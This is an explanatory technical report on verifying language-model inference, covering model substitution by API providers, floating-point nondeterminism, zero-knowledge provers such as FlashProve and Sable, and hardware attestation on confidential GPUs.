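# Verifying AI inference without full zero-knowledge proofs: hardware attestation, recomputation and partial proofs

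## What can be verified about a model's answer

Verifiable inference gives the recipient of a language model's answer some evidence of how the provider produced it. Inference means running a trained model. Most people reach large models through an API, an interface that lets a program send a request to the provider's machines and get text back. Solberg (2026) writes in *Sable* that the client "receives text and nothing else".

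A provider may run a smaller model than the one it sells. A model computes with billions of numbers called weights, and the provider may quantize them more coarsely, storing each in fewer bits to save memory and time at some loss of accuracy. It may also put a different hidden prompt in front of the customer's request, allow the model less "reasoning" text before it answers, or send back a cached answer to an earlier question. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists all of these, along with skipped layers and shortened context, and adds that at low rates of substitution a customer can't detect any of them from the visible text. Some of these changes need not be fraudulent. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider under heavy load may reroute requests to whichever version is free.

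The best-documented cases of model substitution come from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to people who find the official services too expensive or unavailable in their region. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three services. A fingerprinting tool, which compares answers to chosen questions with a library of known models, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to the wrong model. Two of the services seemed to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its plain chat model. The count of 11 is uncertain, because the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions on endpoints that the researchers had set up themselves. Four of the 11 mismatches also point to a larger or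 newer model than the one advertised (GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, for instance), which a wish to save money would not easily explain. The study makes substitution by obscure resellers likely, but gives no rate for established providers.

A milder cheat makes a better test of verification methods. Suppose a provider advertises an 8-bit model and secretly serves 5% of requests from a 4-bit copy. Overflow at peak hours could produce this pattern without much malice. It combines two strategies that Cai and colleagues formalize, quantized substitution and random mixing. If P₈ and P₄ are the probabilities that the two copies assign to each possible answer, customers see

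P = 0.95 P₈ + 0.05 P₄,

which is close to P₈ even before one asks how alike the copies are. Given a perfect test for single answers, a verifier who checks n answers at random misses the 4-bit copy with probability 0.95ⁿ. So 59 checks give a 95% chance of catching it, and 90 checks a 99% chance. Real tests are imperfect, though, and a provider that recognizes a test can route it to the 8-bit model.

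### Five properties

A claim that an answer is "verified" can mean any of five things.

| Property | What it means | What may still be wrong if this is all one knows |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine hardware | The machine is a real chip of the stated make, running firmware its maker recognizes | Any model at all may be running on it |
| Model identity | The weights in use are a particular, previously fixed set | The provider may skip layers, drop context or add a hidden prompt |
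| Request binding | This answer belongs to this request | Some other model may have written it |
| Execution integrity | The stated model computed this answer from this request under the stated settings, with no step skipped or altered | The stated settings may not be the promised ones |
| Correct configuration | The hidden prompt, sampling rule and reasoning budget are the promised ones | The wrong weights may be running under them |

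For "the stated model" to have a definite meaning, both sides need to identify one exact set of weights, which they can do with a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A provider that publishes the hash of its weights has made a commitment, because any later change to the file would create a mismatch. Some commitments also let the provider reveal a few chosen values and prove that they belong to the committed data, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains.

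The 4-bit copy is a different file with a different hash, so serving it breaks model identity for 5% of the answers. If the provider used the 8-bit weights but stored intermediate results in 4 bits, model identity would hold but execution integrity would fail. A machine can also pass a model identity check even when a particular answer came from a different model. In the example, a check that the 8-bit weights are in memory passes because the machine keeps them loaded for the other 95% of requests.

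Request binding is the easiest of the five to provide. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an add-on for existing APIs that hashes the request as the client sent it, hashes the complete response, and has an issuer sign the two hashes together. The client can include a nonce, a random number used once, to help detect reused signatures. Guan states that the scheme does not prove which weights or hardware the provider used, or that there was no hidden prompt. If the signature comes from the original provider, a reseller cannot change requests or replies without the customer being able to detect it. The scheme does not protect customers from the provider itself, which can sign the 4-bit copy's answers like any others.

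Genuine hardware, model identity and request binding together still do not establish execution integrity. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a protocol that ties an outcome to a signed record of the machine's state. A trial on an emulated security chip used a changed hash to simulate a swapped model file. The signature was valid, but the signed state did not match the reference, so the protocol can detect a swapped file. However, it shows only that the outcome and the machine state belong together, not that the model produced that outcome from that input.

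Execution integrity is the strongest of the five properties. It implies request binding, and also model identity for that answer if the statement specifies the weights. A proof that only shows that some weights produced the answer would not rule out the 4-bit copy. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for proving the scores of reward models (models that grade other models' answers), therefore links each weight used in the proof to a registered commitment, so that a provider cannot compute with one model and attach the proof to another. Execution integrity does not imply genuine hardware. Song's proofs, for example, concern whether the provider holds a valid record of the computation, regardless of which chip ran it.

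A proof does not imply correct configuration either, because it covers only what its statement mentions. Solberg, a competitor, gives the example of FlashProve, a prover from the AI company Anthropic and a different system from Song's. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check sampling (the random choice among likely next words), and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as a complete one.

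The statement being verified should include the model's settings, such as the system prompt and sampling rule. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses three signed statements: one fixes the hash of the weights at startup, one fixes the private inputs, and one ties the model, the inputs and the system prompt to the output. Song commits to the hidden prompt and sampling rule together with the weights. Such a commitment shows that the prompt has not changed since the provider fixed it, but only someone who has read the prompt can judge whether the customer would have accepted it.

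### Why honest answers differ

Rerunning a request and comparing the text fails as a check on models as providers normally serve them, even when everyone is honest. Cai and colleagues compared several API services with their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 requests and found no exact matches between the outputs, even with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

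The cause is rounding. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, and the machine rounds after every operation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with three digits, where 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250. The order of additions then matters:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A language model adds up long rows of products at every layer, and the order of addition, which slightly affects the result, depends on how the model is run. Servers group requests that arrive together into a batch, and the graphics processor (GPU) splits the sums differently for batches of different sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting small differences pass from layer to layer until they alter the text. The order also depends on the number of GPUs that share the work and the choice of kernel, the small program that carries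 out one operation, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025). Moving to another type of chip can change both the kernel and the rounding. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's matrix units round differently from one generation to the next in ways the company does not document.

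Researchers disagree about which of these matters most. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines argues that the computations in a model's forward pass repeat exactly when the whole batch is the same, and that results usually vary because server load, which no single customer controls, changes the batch size. The second account is more useful to a verifier because it means that a provider could remove the variation on a given machine by using kernels whose results do not depend on the batch.

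Changing the hardware or batch size can substantially change a model's answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve set-ups (two GPU types, two or four GPUs, three batch sizes) with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. In one case, the first run chose "know" over "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while another chose "have" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, everything after it can differ. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the common 16-bit format BF16, the standard deviation across set-ups on the AIME'24 mathematics test was about 9 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three answers. In 32-bit arithmetic, both deviations fell to zero on that test.

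A mismatch does not prove cheating, because two honest runs can also differ. The verifier can allow a tolerance, but the test must then distinguish the gap between the 8-bit and 4-bit copies from the gap between two honest runs. Alternatively, the provider and verifier can specify the arithmetic so exactly that any difference fails the check. Solberg takes this exact approach and proves an integer version of the model, which the provider must then serve instead of the floating-point one. Differences in configuration make a test with a tolerance even less clear. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that undocumented sampling settings and default system prompts also shift the outputs of honest providers.

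### Whom the verifier has to trust

Evidence for any of the five properties depends on a chip vendor, on someone who holds a reference copy of the model, or on cryptographic assumptions.

Hardware attestation lets a user check what is running on a machine if they trust the chip vendor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. The machine uses a key held in hardware to sign an attestation, a statement of which hardware, firmware and software are running. The attestation identifies each piece by a measurement, a hash that the hardware records. Cai and colleagues describe this as shifting trust from the provider's honesty to the integrity of the hardware manufacturer. According to Song, that includes trusting the vendor's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance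 to side channels, such as leaks through timing. Someone also has to know what the measured software does, since a program that sends every twentieth request to a 4-bit copy of the model would still have a valid hash.

Someone who holds a reference copy of the model can put the same questions to it and to the served model and compare the answers statistically, or recompute a recorded request. Song notes that exact re-execution requires the weights, the full context in plain text and the random seed used for sampling, none of which the customer of a closed model has. For such models, the holder has to be an auditor, an inspector or a second operator, and the customer must trust that party to hold the right copy and report truthfully. Some schemes spread this trust across several operators. Xia and colleagues mention replicated execution with a dispute procedure, which works if at least one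 operator is honest.

Cryptographic proofs need neither party. The prover writes the computation as a large set of equations and convinces the verifier that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them all. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else, so the weights stay secret. The verifier must still assume that nobody can do certain mathematical tasks, such as finding two files with the same hash. Solberg argues that this is the only available kind of evidence that lets anyone check an answer at any later time without the weights. But on one Blackwell GPU, producing Solberg's proofs takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in his own integer serving engine, and the proofs are not yet zero-knowledge.

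A provider's signature on its own answers is not another basis for trust. Song describes such a receipt as a statement by the party that may be cheating. The signature may still be useful in a later dispute, because the provider cannot deny having sent the answer.

Whichever basis the verifier chooses, someone has to establish that the hash belongs to the model named on the price list. Anyone can do this for an open-weight model by downloading the published file and computing its hash. If the weights are closed, the verifier has to rely on a person or organization that examined the model and recorded the hash at the time.

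## Full zero-knowledge proofs and their cost in late 2026

A full proof doesn't require trusting the chip or whoever holds the weights, so there would be little reason to settle for weaker evidence if full proofs were cheap. By November 2026, two research prototypes had each proved inference of a large model on a single GPU, one model with 32 billion parameters (weights) and the other with 400 billion, at roughly 40 to 95 times the cost of the inference itself. Proving one answer costs a few cents, but proving every answer would be expensive. The proofs also cover only a modified version of the model working on fairly short texts. Writers on verification often rule out full proofs because of their cost. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that tools such as zero-knowledge proofs "remain infeasible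 for use for large models", which was a fair description of the provers of 2024.

### How to prove a transformer's computation

Almost all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer passes a list of numbers (activations) for each token to the next layer. A layer multiplies the activations by weight matrices and, between multiplications, applies non-linear functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. Softmax is used in attention, the step that adds information from earlier tokens to each token's activations.

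Proof systems work with integers, so the developer first writes an integer version of the model. In Sable, Solberg stores the weights and the inputs of matrix products as integers from −127 to 127, with scales that are powers of two, so rescaling takes only a bit shift and rounding. Precomputed tables replace the exponential and similar functions.

Once the reply exists, the prover can run the model in a single pass over the prompt and reply to get its scores at every position, then show that each token of the reply follows from those scores. The prover therefore does not have to replay the generation token by token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that encoding the generation process would take either a set of equations that grows with the square of the text's length or a computationally heavy simulation of computer memory.

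Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and the sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that 3, 5, 2 and 4 add up to 14. It labels the numbers with two bits and writes down a polynomial that takes these values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1):

g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y.

The prover then sums g over y only and sends s(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 8 − 2x. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 14 and picks a random x, say 10. The prover must now show that g(10,0) + g(10,1) = s(10) = −12, so it sends t(y) = g(10,y) = −7 + 2y. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = −12 and picks a random y, say 5. The claim about the sum has now been reduced to a claim about one point, g(10,5) = t(5) = 3. A prover who had claimed 15 would have needed to send a wrong line for s to pass the first check. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random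 x would almost certainly leave that prover with another false claim to prove.

A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n such rounds. If the polynomials have degree at most d in each variable and the verifier draws its challenges from a set F, it accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/|F|. In Sable, |F| is about 2¹²⁴.

Sumcheck suits matrix products because multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, while proving the product afterwards takes on the order of n². The protocol ends with a claim about a single point of each matrix. The prover carries claims about activations back to the layer that produced them, working from the model's output to its input, and proves claims about weights against a commitment to those weights.

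Rounding and softmax do not fit into short polynomials. For these the prover shows that each pair of input and output is a row in a fixed table, which is called a lookup. If the computation used the values a₁, a₂, … and the prover says that it used table row v a total of m(v) times, the verifier tests at a random Z whether

Σᵢ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σᵥ m(v)/(Z − v).

A value missing from the table would add a term on the left that nothing on the right can cancel. But the arithmetic runs modulo a prime p (about 2³¹ in Sable), so p copies of the same missing value would add up to zero. Because one proof can contain far more than p lookups, Solberg splits them into chunks of at most 2³⁰. An equation can also hold modulo p but fail for ordinary integers, so every step of the proof needs a bound that keeps its numbers below p.

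The prover must commit to the weights and many intermediate values before it learns the random challenges. It encodes them with a Reed–Solomon code, which adds enough redundancy that two different inputs disagree in more than half of the encoded positions. It then hashes the result into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top hash fixes everything below it. Opening a small number of random positions (153 in Sable) exposes inconsistent data with high probability. The prover derives the challenges by hashing what it has already sent, so nobody has to supply them live. In any proof system, a proof is of little use unless the verifier can match its weights to a known commitment.

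### Where the cost comes from

Matrix products take little work to prove, so most of the prover's work comes from the number of values it has to handle. For one 4,096-token text through Qwen2.5-32B, Sable commits to 83 billion intermediate values and makes 108 billion lookups, or about 20 million values and 26 million lookups per token. Ordinary inference discards most intermediate values once the next operation has used them, but a prover must encode and hash them, then use them again when the challenges arrive.

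AI chips are also poorly suited to generating proofs, because they get their speed from units that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. According to Xia and colleagues, proof systems use numbers of 31 to 64 bits, or about 256 bits in older designs based on elliptic curves, and GPU provers did not use the fast matrix units until very recently. A single 256-bit multiplication requires many smaller integer operations. Much of the recent progress comes from moving to small prime fields, whose elements each fit into one machine word.

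Memory is the next limit. The record of a 16,384-token proof in Sable has about 600 billion values, too many to fit on the GPU or in the host's memory. Solberg's prover works through the model one layer at a time, in two passes, and recomputes values that it does not have room to store.

Attention takes more work to prove as the text gets longer. Each pair of a token and an earlier token adds one committed value, one lookup and two further terms in every attention head of every layer, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. Sable took 398 seconds for a single text of 16,384 tokens, but 253 seconds for the same number of tokens split into four separate texts of 4,096.

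No single optimization would remove all of this overhead. Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the main bottleneck depends on the proof system and the length of the input. Some of the work can be shared across texts, however. Opening the commitment to fixed weights takes about the same time regardless of input length, which helps explain why Sable proves four texts together in only 2.7 times as long as it takes to prove one.

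### From zkLLM to proofs on one GPU

zkLLM, published by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang in 2024, took 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself requires about 5 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, which would take the chip roughly a third of a second at half its peak speed. On this estimate, proving the pass took about 2,400 times as long as running it. Claims that proofs are "thousands of times slower" than inference come from systems of this kind. The ratio for a complete proof may have been higher, because Gailly and colleagues say that zkLLM concentrates on particular components such as softmax.

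DeepProve and zkAgent extended proofs to whole generated texts, but on much smaller models. The GPT-2 in DeepProve's tests has 124 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of zkLLM's model. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small Gemma 3 model, and up to 1,855 when several machines share the work. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Xia and colleagues list zkAgent's proving time as about 0.30 seconds per generated token for GPT-2, close to DeepProve's 0.34. Both systems ran on ordinary server processors.

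Full zero-knowledge proofs became practical for large models only with the latest systems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which summarizes the technical report on Anthropic's FlashProve, an earlier prover called VerInf takes 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. At its full rate, FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens of the same model in about nine seconds. Anthropic made this comparison itself, and batching accounts for part of the gap.

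Dividing proving time by parameters and tokens gives a rough way to compare systems. Solberg puts zkLLM at 30 picoseconds per parameter per token, FlashProve at 0.56, and his own system at 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. The systems do not prove the same thing, and newer GPUs explain some of the drop, but a roughly fiftyfold drop in two years is too large to attribute to hardware alone. Training is further behind, with proofs of fine-tuning steps still taking about a thousand times as long as the steps themselves, according to Xia and colleagues.

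### FlashProve and Sable

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released the code on 2 November 2026. Solberg, of MoonMath.ai, published Sable the same month. The table's FlashProve figures come from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and its Sable figures come from Solberg.

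| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all its parameters for each token |
| Hardware | One H100 GPU, 24 processor cores | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second | 44 tokens a second for one text of 4,096 tokens, 65 for four |
| Proving overhead | 72 to 94, against 8-bit serving | 41 to 50 against its own integer engine, about 90 against 8-bit serving |
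| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Verification | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Zero-knowledge | Yes | No |

FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second counts context tokens, most of which are not checked output. Solberg explains that the prover processes 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together in 223 seconds. By default, each proof checks only one token, the one that should follow the window. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but a token can pass without being the model's first choice. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic measured no difference in speed between the two modes. Proving a window on its own takes more time per window than proving a batch. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on another verification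 scheme that shares its name with a Meta model, gives FlashProve's time for a single proof as 58.8 seconds.

The provider also has to commit to the weights in advance, which takes 39 minutes on the same machine and must be repeated after about 16 million requests. One H100 running at full speed would take almost five years to handle that many requests, but a thousand would take less than two days. Each customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and a proof with each answer.

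Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for formal mathematics, to write machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security. The proofs show that a reference verifier, also written in Lean, accepts only what the security theorem covers. The fast C++ verifier has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the reference on every test. Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic describes the repository as an unmaintained research artifact, according to Ticong, and has announced no plan to use it in its commercial services.

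Sable proves a more complete statement. One proof covers every token of the reply, the stopping rule and any random sampling choices. The sampling seed depends on a nonce supplied by the customer, so the provider cannot pick a convenient seed on its own. Proving a text of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents at a GPU rental price of $2.50 an hour. A text of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents.

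However, Sable's proofs leak the model's weights. Each proof opens the committed weights at random positions, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct them all. One GPU would produce that many in three weeks, so a provider that used Sable for a closed model would soon reveal all its weights. The customer must also see the entire input, including any system prompt. Solberg therefore recommends the present version for auditors of open-weight models. He plans to add a second proof showing that the verifier would have accepted the first, which would shrink the result and hide the weights. He has built only the hashing part, which would add about 6% to the proving time in the 4,096-token case.

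Attestable, a start-up, claims comparable speed with a much smaller proof. Xia and colleagues list its August 2026 figures as 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB, and note that they come from a vendor's blog post without peer review. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company calls them alpha results and gives a limit of 16,000 tokens. The speed is believable because it falls between Sable's 44 and 65 tokens a second for a model of about the same size. But Infobae reports that Attestable has not published its code, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the proofs are sound.

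### The integer version and the served model

Providers serve floating-point models, and a proof of the integer version does not directly verify them. Solberg compared the two on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same next token highest as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. An 8-bit version of the kind providers already use did so at 95.5%. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 8.3% higher than the original's, compared with 0.7% higher for the 8-bit version.

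The damage is smaller on benchmarks. The integer version scored 81.8% on the MMLU knowledge test, against 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 88.6%. Small numerical errors can still change behaviour in ways the scores don't measure. When Solberg converted Qwen3-32B, 527 of the converted model's 1,319 GSM8K answers opened with step-by-step musing, against 92 for the original. Customers would probably notice that, and an evaluator could not assume that findings about the original also hold for the converted model.

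FlashProve has the same problem. Solberg reports that its integer model's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Such rates rule out proving ordinary replies after the fact. If each position differed independently with probability 6.8%, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies generated by conventional inference matched the integer model's top token at every position.

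A provider has two ways around this. It can serve the integer version, for which Solberg wrote an engine. With 32 requests at a time, the engine delivered 58% of the throughput of an 8-bit floating-point version on the same GPU, and proving adds further overhead. Or the provider can keep its floating-point model and prove only that the reply is plausible under the integer version, as FlashProve's looser mode does. This makes small cheats harder to detect. If the provider with the secret 4-bit copy officially serves the integer version, an exact proof against a commitment to the 8-bit weights would fail on almost any long reply from the copy. A criterion loose enough to allow for rounding differences could accept many of those replies, because the two copies mostly assign the highest probability to the same tokens.

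Better integer versions would narrow the gap. Solberg estimates that storing two of attention's inputs in 12 bits instead of 8 would reverse about a third of the increase in perplexity on Qwen2.5-32B. It would also make proofs 30% slower at 4,096 tokens and 68% slower at 16,384.

Song also objects that, for closed models, proof failures can leak information to an attacker who sends enough queries. An honest provider may sometimes be unable to produce a proof because the floating-point and integer versions give different answers, and each such failure depends on hidden activations. Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid the integer version altogether by proving a sample of the steps of a floating-point computation within a tolerance.

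### Proving every answer

At an overhead of 45, a provider that proves every answer does 46 units of computing for each unit of inference. If it runs inference on 10,000 GPUs, it needs another 450,000 for the proofs. No large provider could absorb that for routine traffic. The added computing is proportional to the share of answers proved, so proving one answer in a hundred would add 45%, and one in a thousand would add 4.5%.

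The figure of 45 depends heavily on the baseline. Processing a prompt is much faster per token than generating a reply, because the model can read all the prompt's tokens at once, but proving takes about the same time for both. Anthropic compares FlashProve with prompt processing, so FlashProve's overhead looks worse than it would for a long reply. Solberg's headline range comes from texts with only 16 generated tokens, and its baseline is his own integer engine handling small jobs.

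His serving tests allow a more realistic estimate. With 32 requests at once, each with a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512, his integer engine spends about 2.4 seconds of GPU time per request, and the 8-bit floating-point version spends 1.4 seconds. At Sable's measured speeds, proving the 4,608 tokens would take between 71 and 104 seconds, depending on whether the prover can combine several texts. That is 30 to 43 times the integer engine's time and 51 to 74 times the 8-bit version's. An overhead of 45 times is therefore a reasonable working figure for this prover, though slightly low, since a provider would compare proving time with its fastest way of serving.

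The same overhead is small in absolute terms for a single answer. The GPU time for the 4,096-token text costs about 0.13 cents in Solberg's engine, and the proof adds 6.4 cents and a minute and a half of waiting. That is unreasonable for a chat message, but someone with a lot at stake in one answer might readily accept it.

### What nobody has yet proved

Closed frontier models most need outside verification, but published proofs fall short of what they require in several ways. Model size may be the smallest obstacle. FlashProve moves the weights through the GPU in layer-sized pieces, so one 80 GB GPU with about 290 GB of ordinary memory can handle a 400-billion-parameter model. The computation it needs depends mainly on how many parameters each token uses. It supports only mixture-of-experts models, which use a small part of their weights for each token. Providers do not publish the sizes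 of their largest models, but a larger mixture-of-experts model should mostly need more time and memory.

Length is a harder limit. A window of 1,024 tokens is too short for many ordinary conversations, and for models that reason over thousands of tokens before answering. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens, but it ran out of memory on a 32,000-token text, using a GPU with 96 GB. At 16,384 tokens, attention makes up about half of the proving work. At eight times that length, or 131,072 tokens, the attention work would grow 64-fold and the rest 8-fold. By a crude extrapolation, the proof would take around four hours and cost about ten dollars on a GPU with enough memory. Inference also slows down on long texts, so the overhead relative to inference need not rise as steeply as the price of the proof. Models in which most layers attend only to nearby tokens would be much cheaper to prove.

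Neither system proves native floating-point inference, and neither offers zero knowledge together with exact proofs of sampled replies. Solberg describes each zero-knowledge component that Sable lacks as standard, but combining these components with a layer-by-layer prover still needs its own security analysis. Even FlashProve conceals only the weights. According to Infobae, the architecture stays visible. A frontier provider may consider the number and shape of its model's layers a trade secret and refuse to publish them for a proof. Anthropic warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk that this version does not address.

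## Attested inference on confidential GPUs

Producing an answer with a full proof takes at least 40 times as much computation as producing the answer alone. Chips with built-in attestation can supply evidence about the answer for a few per cent more computation, if the verifier trusts the companies that make them. The usual arrangement combines two trusted execution environments (TEEs), a confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's own software never holds. Intel's version of this technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The GPU's confidential mode blocks the host from the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the processor. NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300.

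*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype of such a service, which runs Meta's Llama-3 8B on Intel TDX and one H100. The prototype is meant to protect privacy by letting users check, before sending a prompt, that neither the provider nor the cloud company can read it. Most of the same steps also help a verifier find out what produced an answer.

### One request, from boot to answer

Evidence collection begins when the virtual machine starts. In a measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it, and the hardware stores the hashes where later software can add to them but not overwrite them. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), explains that the GPU performs a secure boot, in which it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Unlike a secure boot, a measured boot doesn't stop unapproved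 code from running, so someone has to compare the recorded hashes with the expected values.

The GPU also signs its own report. NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU boots, it derives a second key for signing reports and certifies that key with the first, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for Hopper GPUs. To check a report, the verifier follows the certificate chain back to NVIDIA, asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and downloads the reference hashes for the driver and firmware versions listed in the report. If the measured hashes match, the GPU is genuine and running known firmware in confidential mode.

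A GPU report does not cover the program that sends the GPU its work. Intel (2026) therefore warns that attesting the GPU alone is not a complete solution, and recommends checking the CPU and GPU together. In *OpenPcc*, the machine collects a signed report from the CPU, which Intel calls a quote, and another from the GPU, and sends both to Intel's attestation service. The service checks the quote, forwards the GPU report to NVIDIA's equivalent service, and returns one signed token with both results. A single request can cover up to eight GPUs.

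If the processor and GPU reports were separate, an operator could pair a good processor report with one from an idle GPU elsewhere. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) prevents this by placing the GPU report in a field of the TDX quote that software in the virtual machine can fill. *C8s* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence for both Intel and AMD processors. Both designs rely on the measured software to collect the GPU's report and then send its work to that same GPU.

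A signed report could be old, and the machine could have changed since it was signed. To let the verifier detect an old report, the chip signs a fresh nonce from the verifier along with the measurements. In the prototype, Intel's service chooses the nonce, and a gateway stores the resulting token for up to five minutes so that users do not each have to wait for a new one. A user therefore learns that the machine passed within the last five minutes, and can request a new attestation if they need fresher evidence.

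The user also has to know that the prompt is going to the machine in the report. Attestation establishes the properties of some environment, and *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a secure connection has to tie those properties to the endpoint that receives the client's data. Otherwise an operator could show a genuine report from one machine and collect the prompts on another. The prototype prevents this with a pair of keys that the virtual machine generates at startup. The private key never leaves the machine. The signed token contains

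h = SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key),

where ‖ joins the two values end to end. The user's software receives the public key with the token, computes h again and stops if the values differ. It also checks the token's signature and compares its contents with a list of requirements: debugging must be off, for example, and the GPU's measurements must have matched their reference values. Together these checks take 1.5 milliseconds.

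The user's software then derives an encryption key that only it and the attested machine can compute. It encrypts the prompt with this key and sends it through the gateway, which cannot read it. Inside the virtual machine, the serving program decrypts the prompt, runs the model on the GPU, encrypts the answer with the same key and deletes the prompt and intermediate data. Because nobody else has the key, the user knows that the answer came from the attested machine.

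### From genuine hardware to model identity

None of these steps identifies the model. According to *OpenPcc*, the measurements cover the firmware, kernel and application code. They don't cover the weights, which a server normally loads from disk after booting. The token would look the same if the machine had loaded a lower-precision copy of Llama or a different model.

The fix is to have attested code hash the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a proprietary model behind an open-source server. The attestation includes the server's hash, and the verifier can read its source code. The server hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the attestation evidence. The verifier trusts this hash because the server's code computes it correctly and the chip attests that this code is running. The weights can stay secret. The server's code could also contain the expected hash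 and load only weights that match it, so the server's own hash would identify the model.

The hash has to be computed from the bytes the model uses. If the server hashes a file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, the operator can swap the file in between. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* avoids this for the private inputs to its model by hashing the copy already in protected memory. When data is too large to keep there, the program checks it against the recorded hash on each read. The same precautions work for weights.

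The server has to hash the model's weights only once per start. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports that this took 58 to 65 seconds for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a TDX machine with an H100. If those models used 16-bit weights, the rate was a little under 0.3 gigabytes a second, which is slow for SHA-256. At that rate, a 400-gigabyte model would need about 25 minutes. A provider could shorten this time by hashing many pieces in parallel and then hashing the list of results.

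Some systems instead use attestation to control which machines can decrypt a model's weights. The owner encrypts the weights, and a key server releases the key only to a virtual machine with the right measurements. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* does this with an encrypted disk, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the same approach for model decryption keys. This protects the owner from the operator, but it doesn't prove to a customer which model is running, since a machine that can decrypt one model may be running another.

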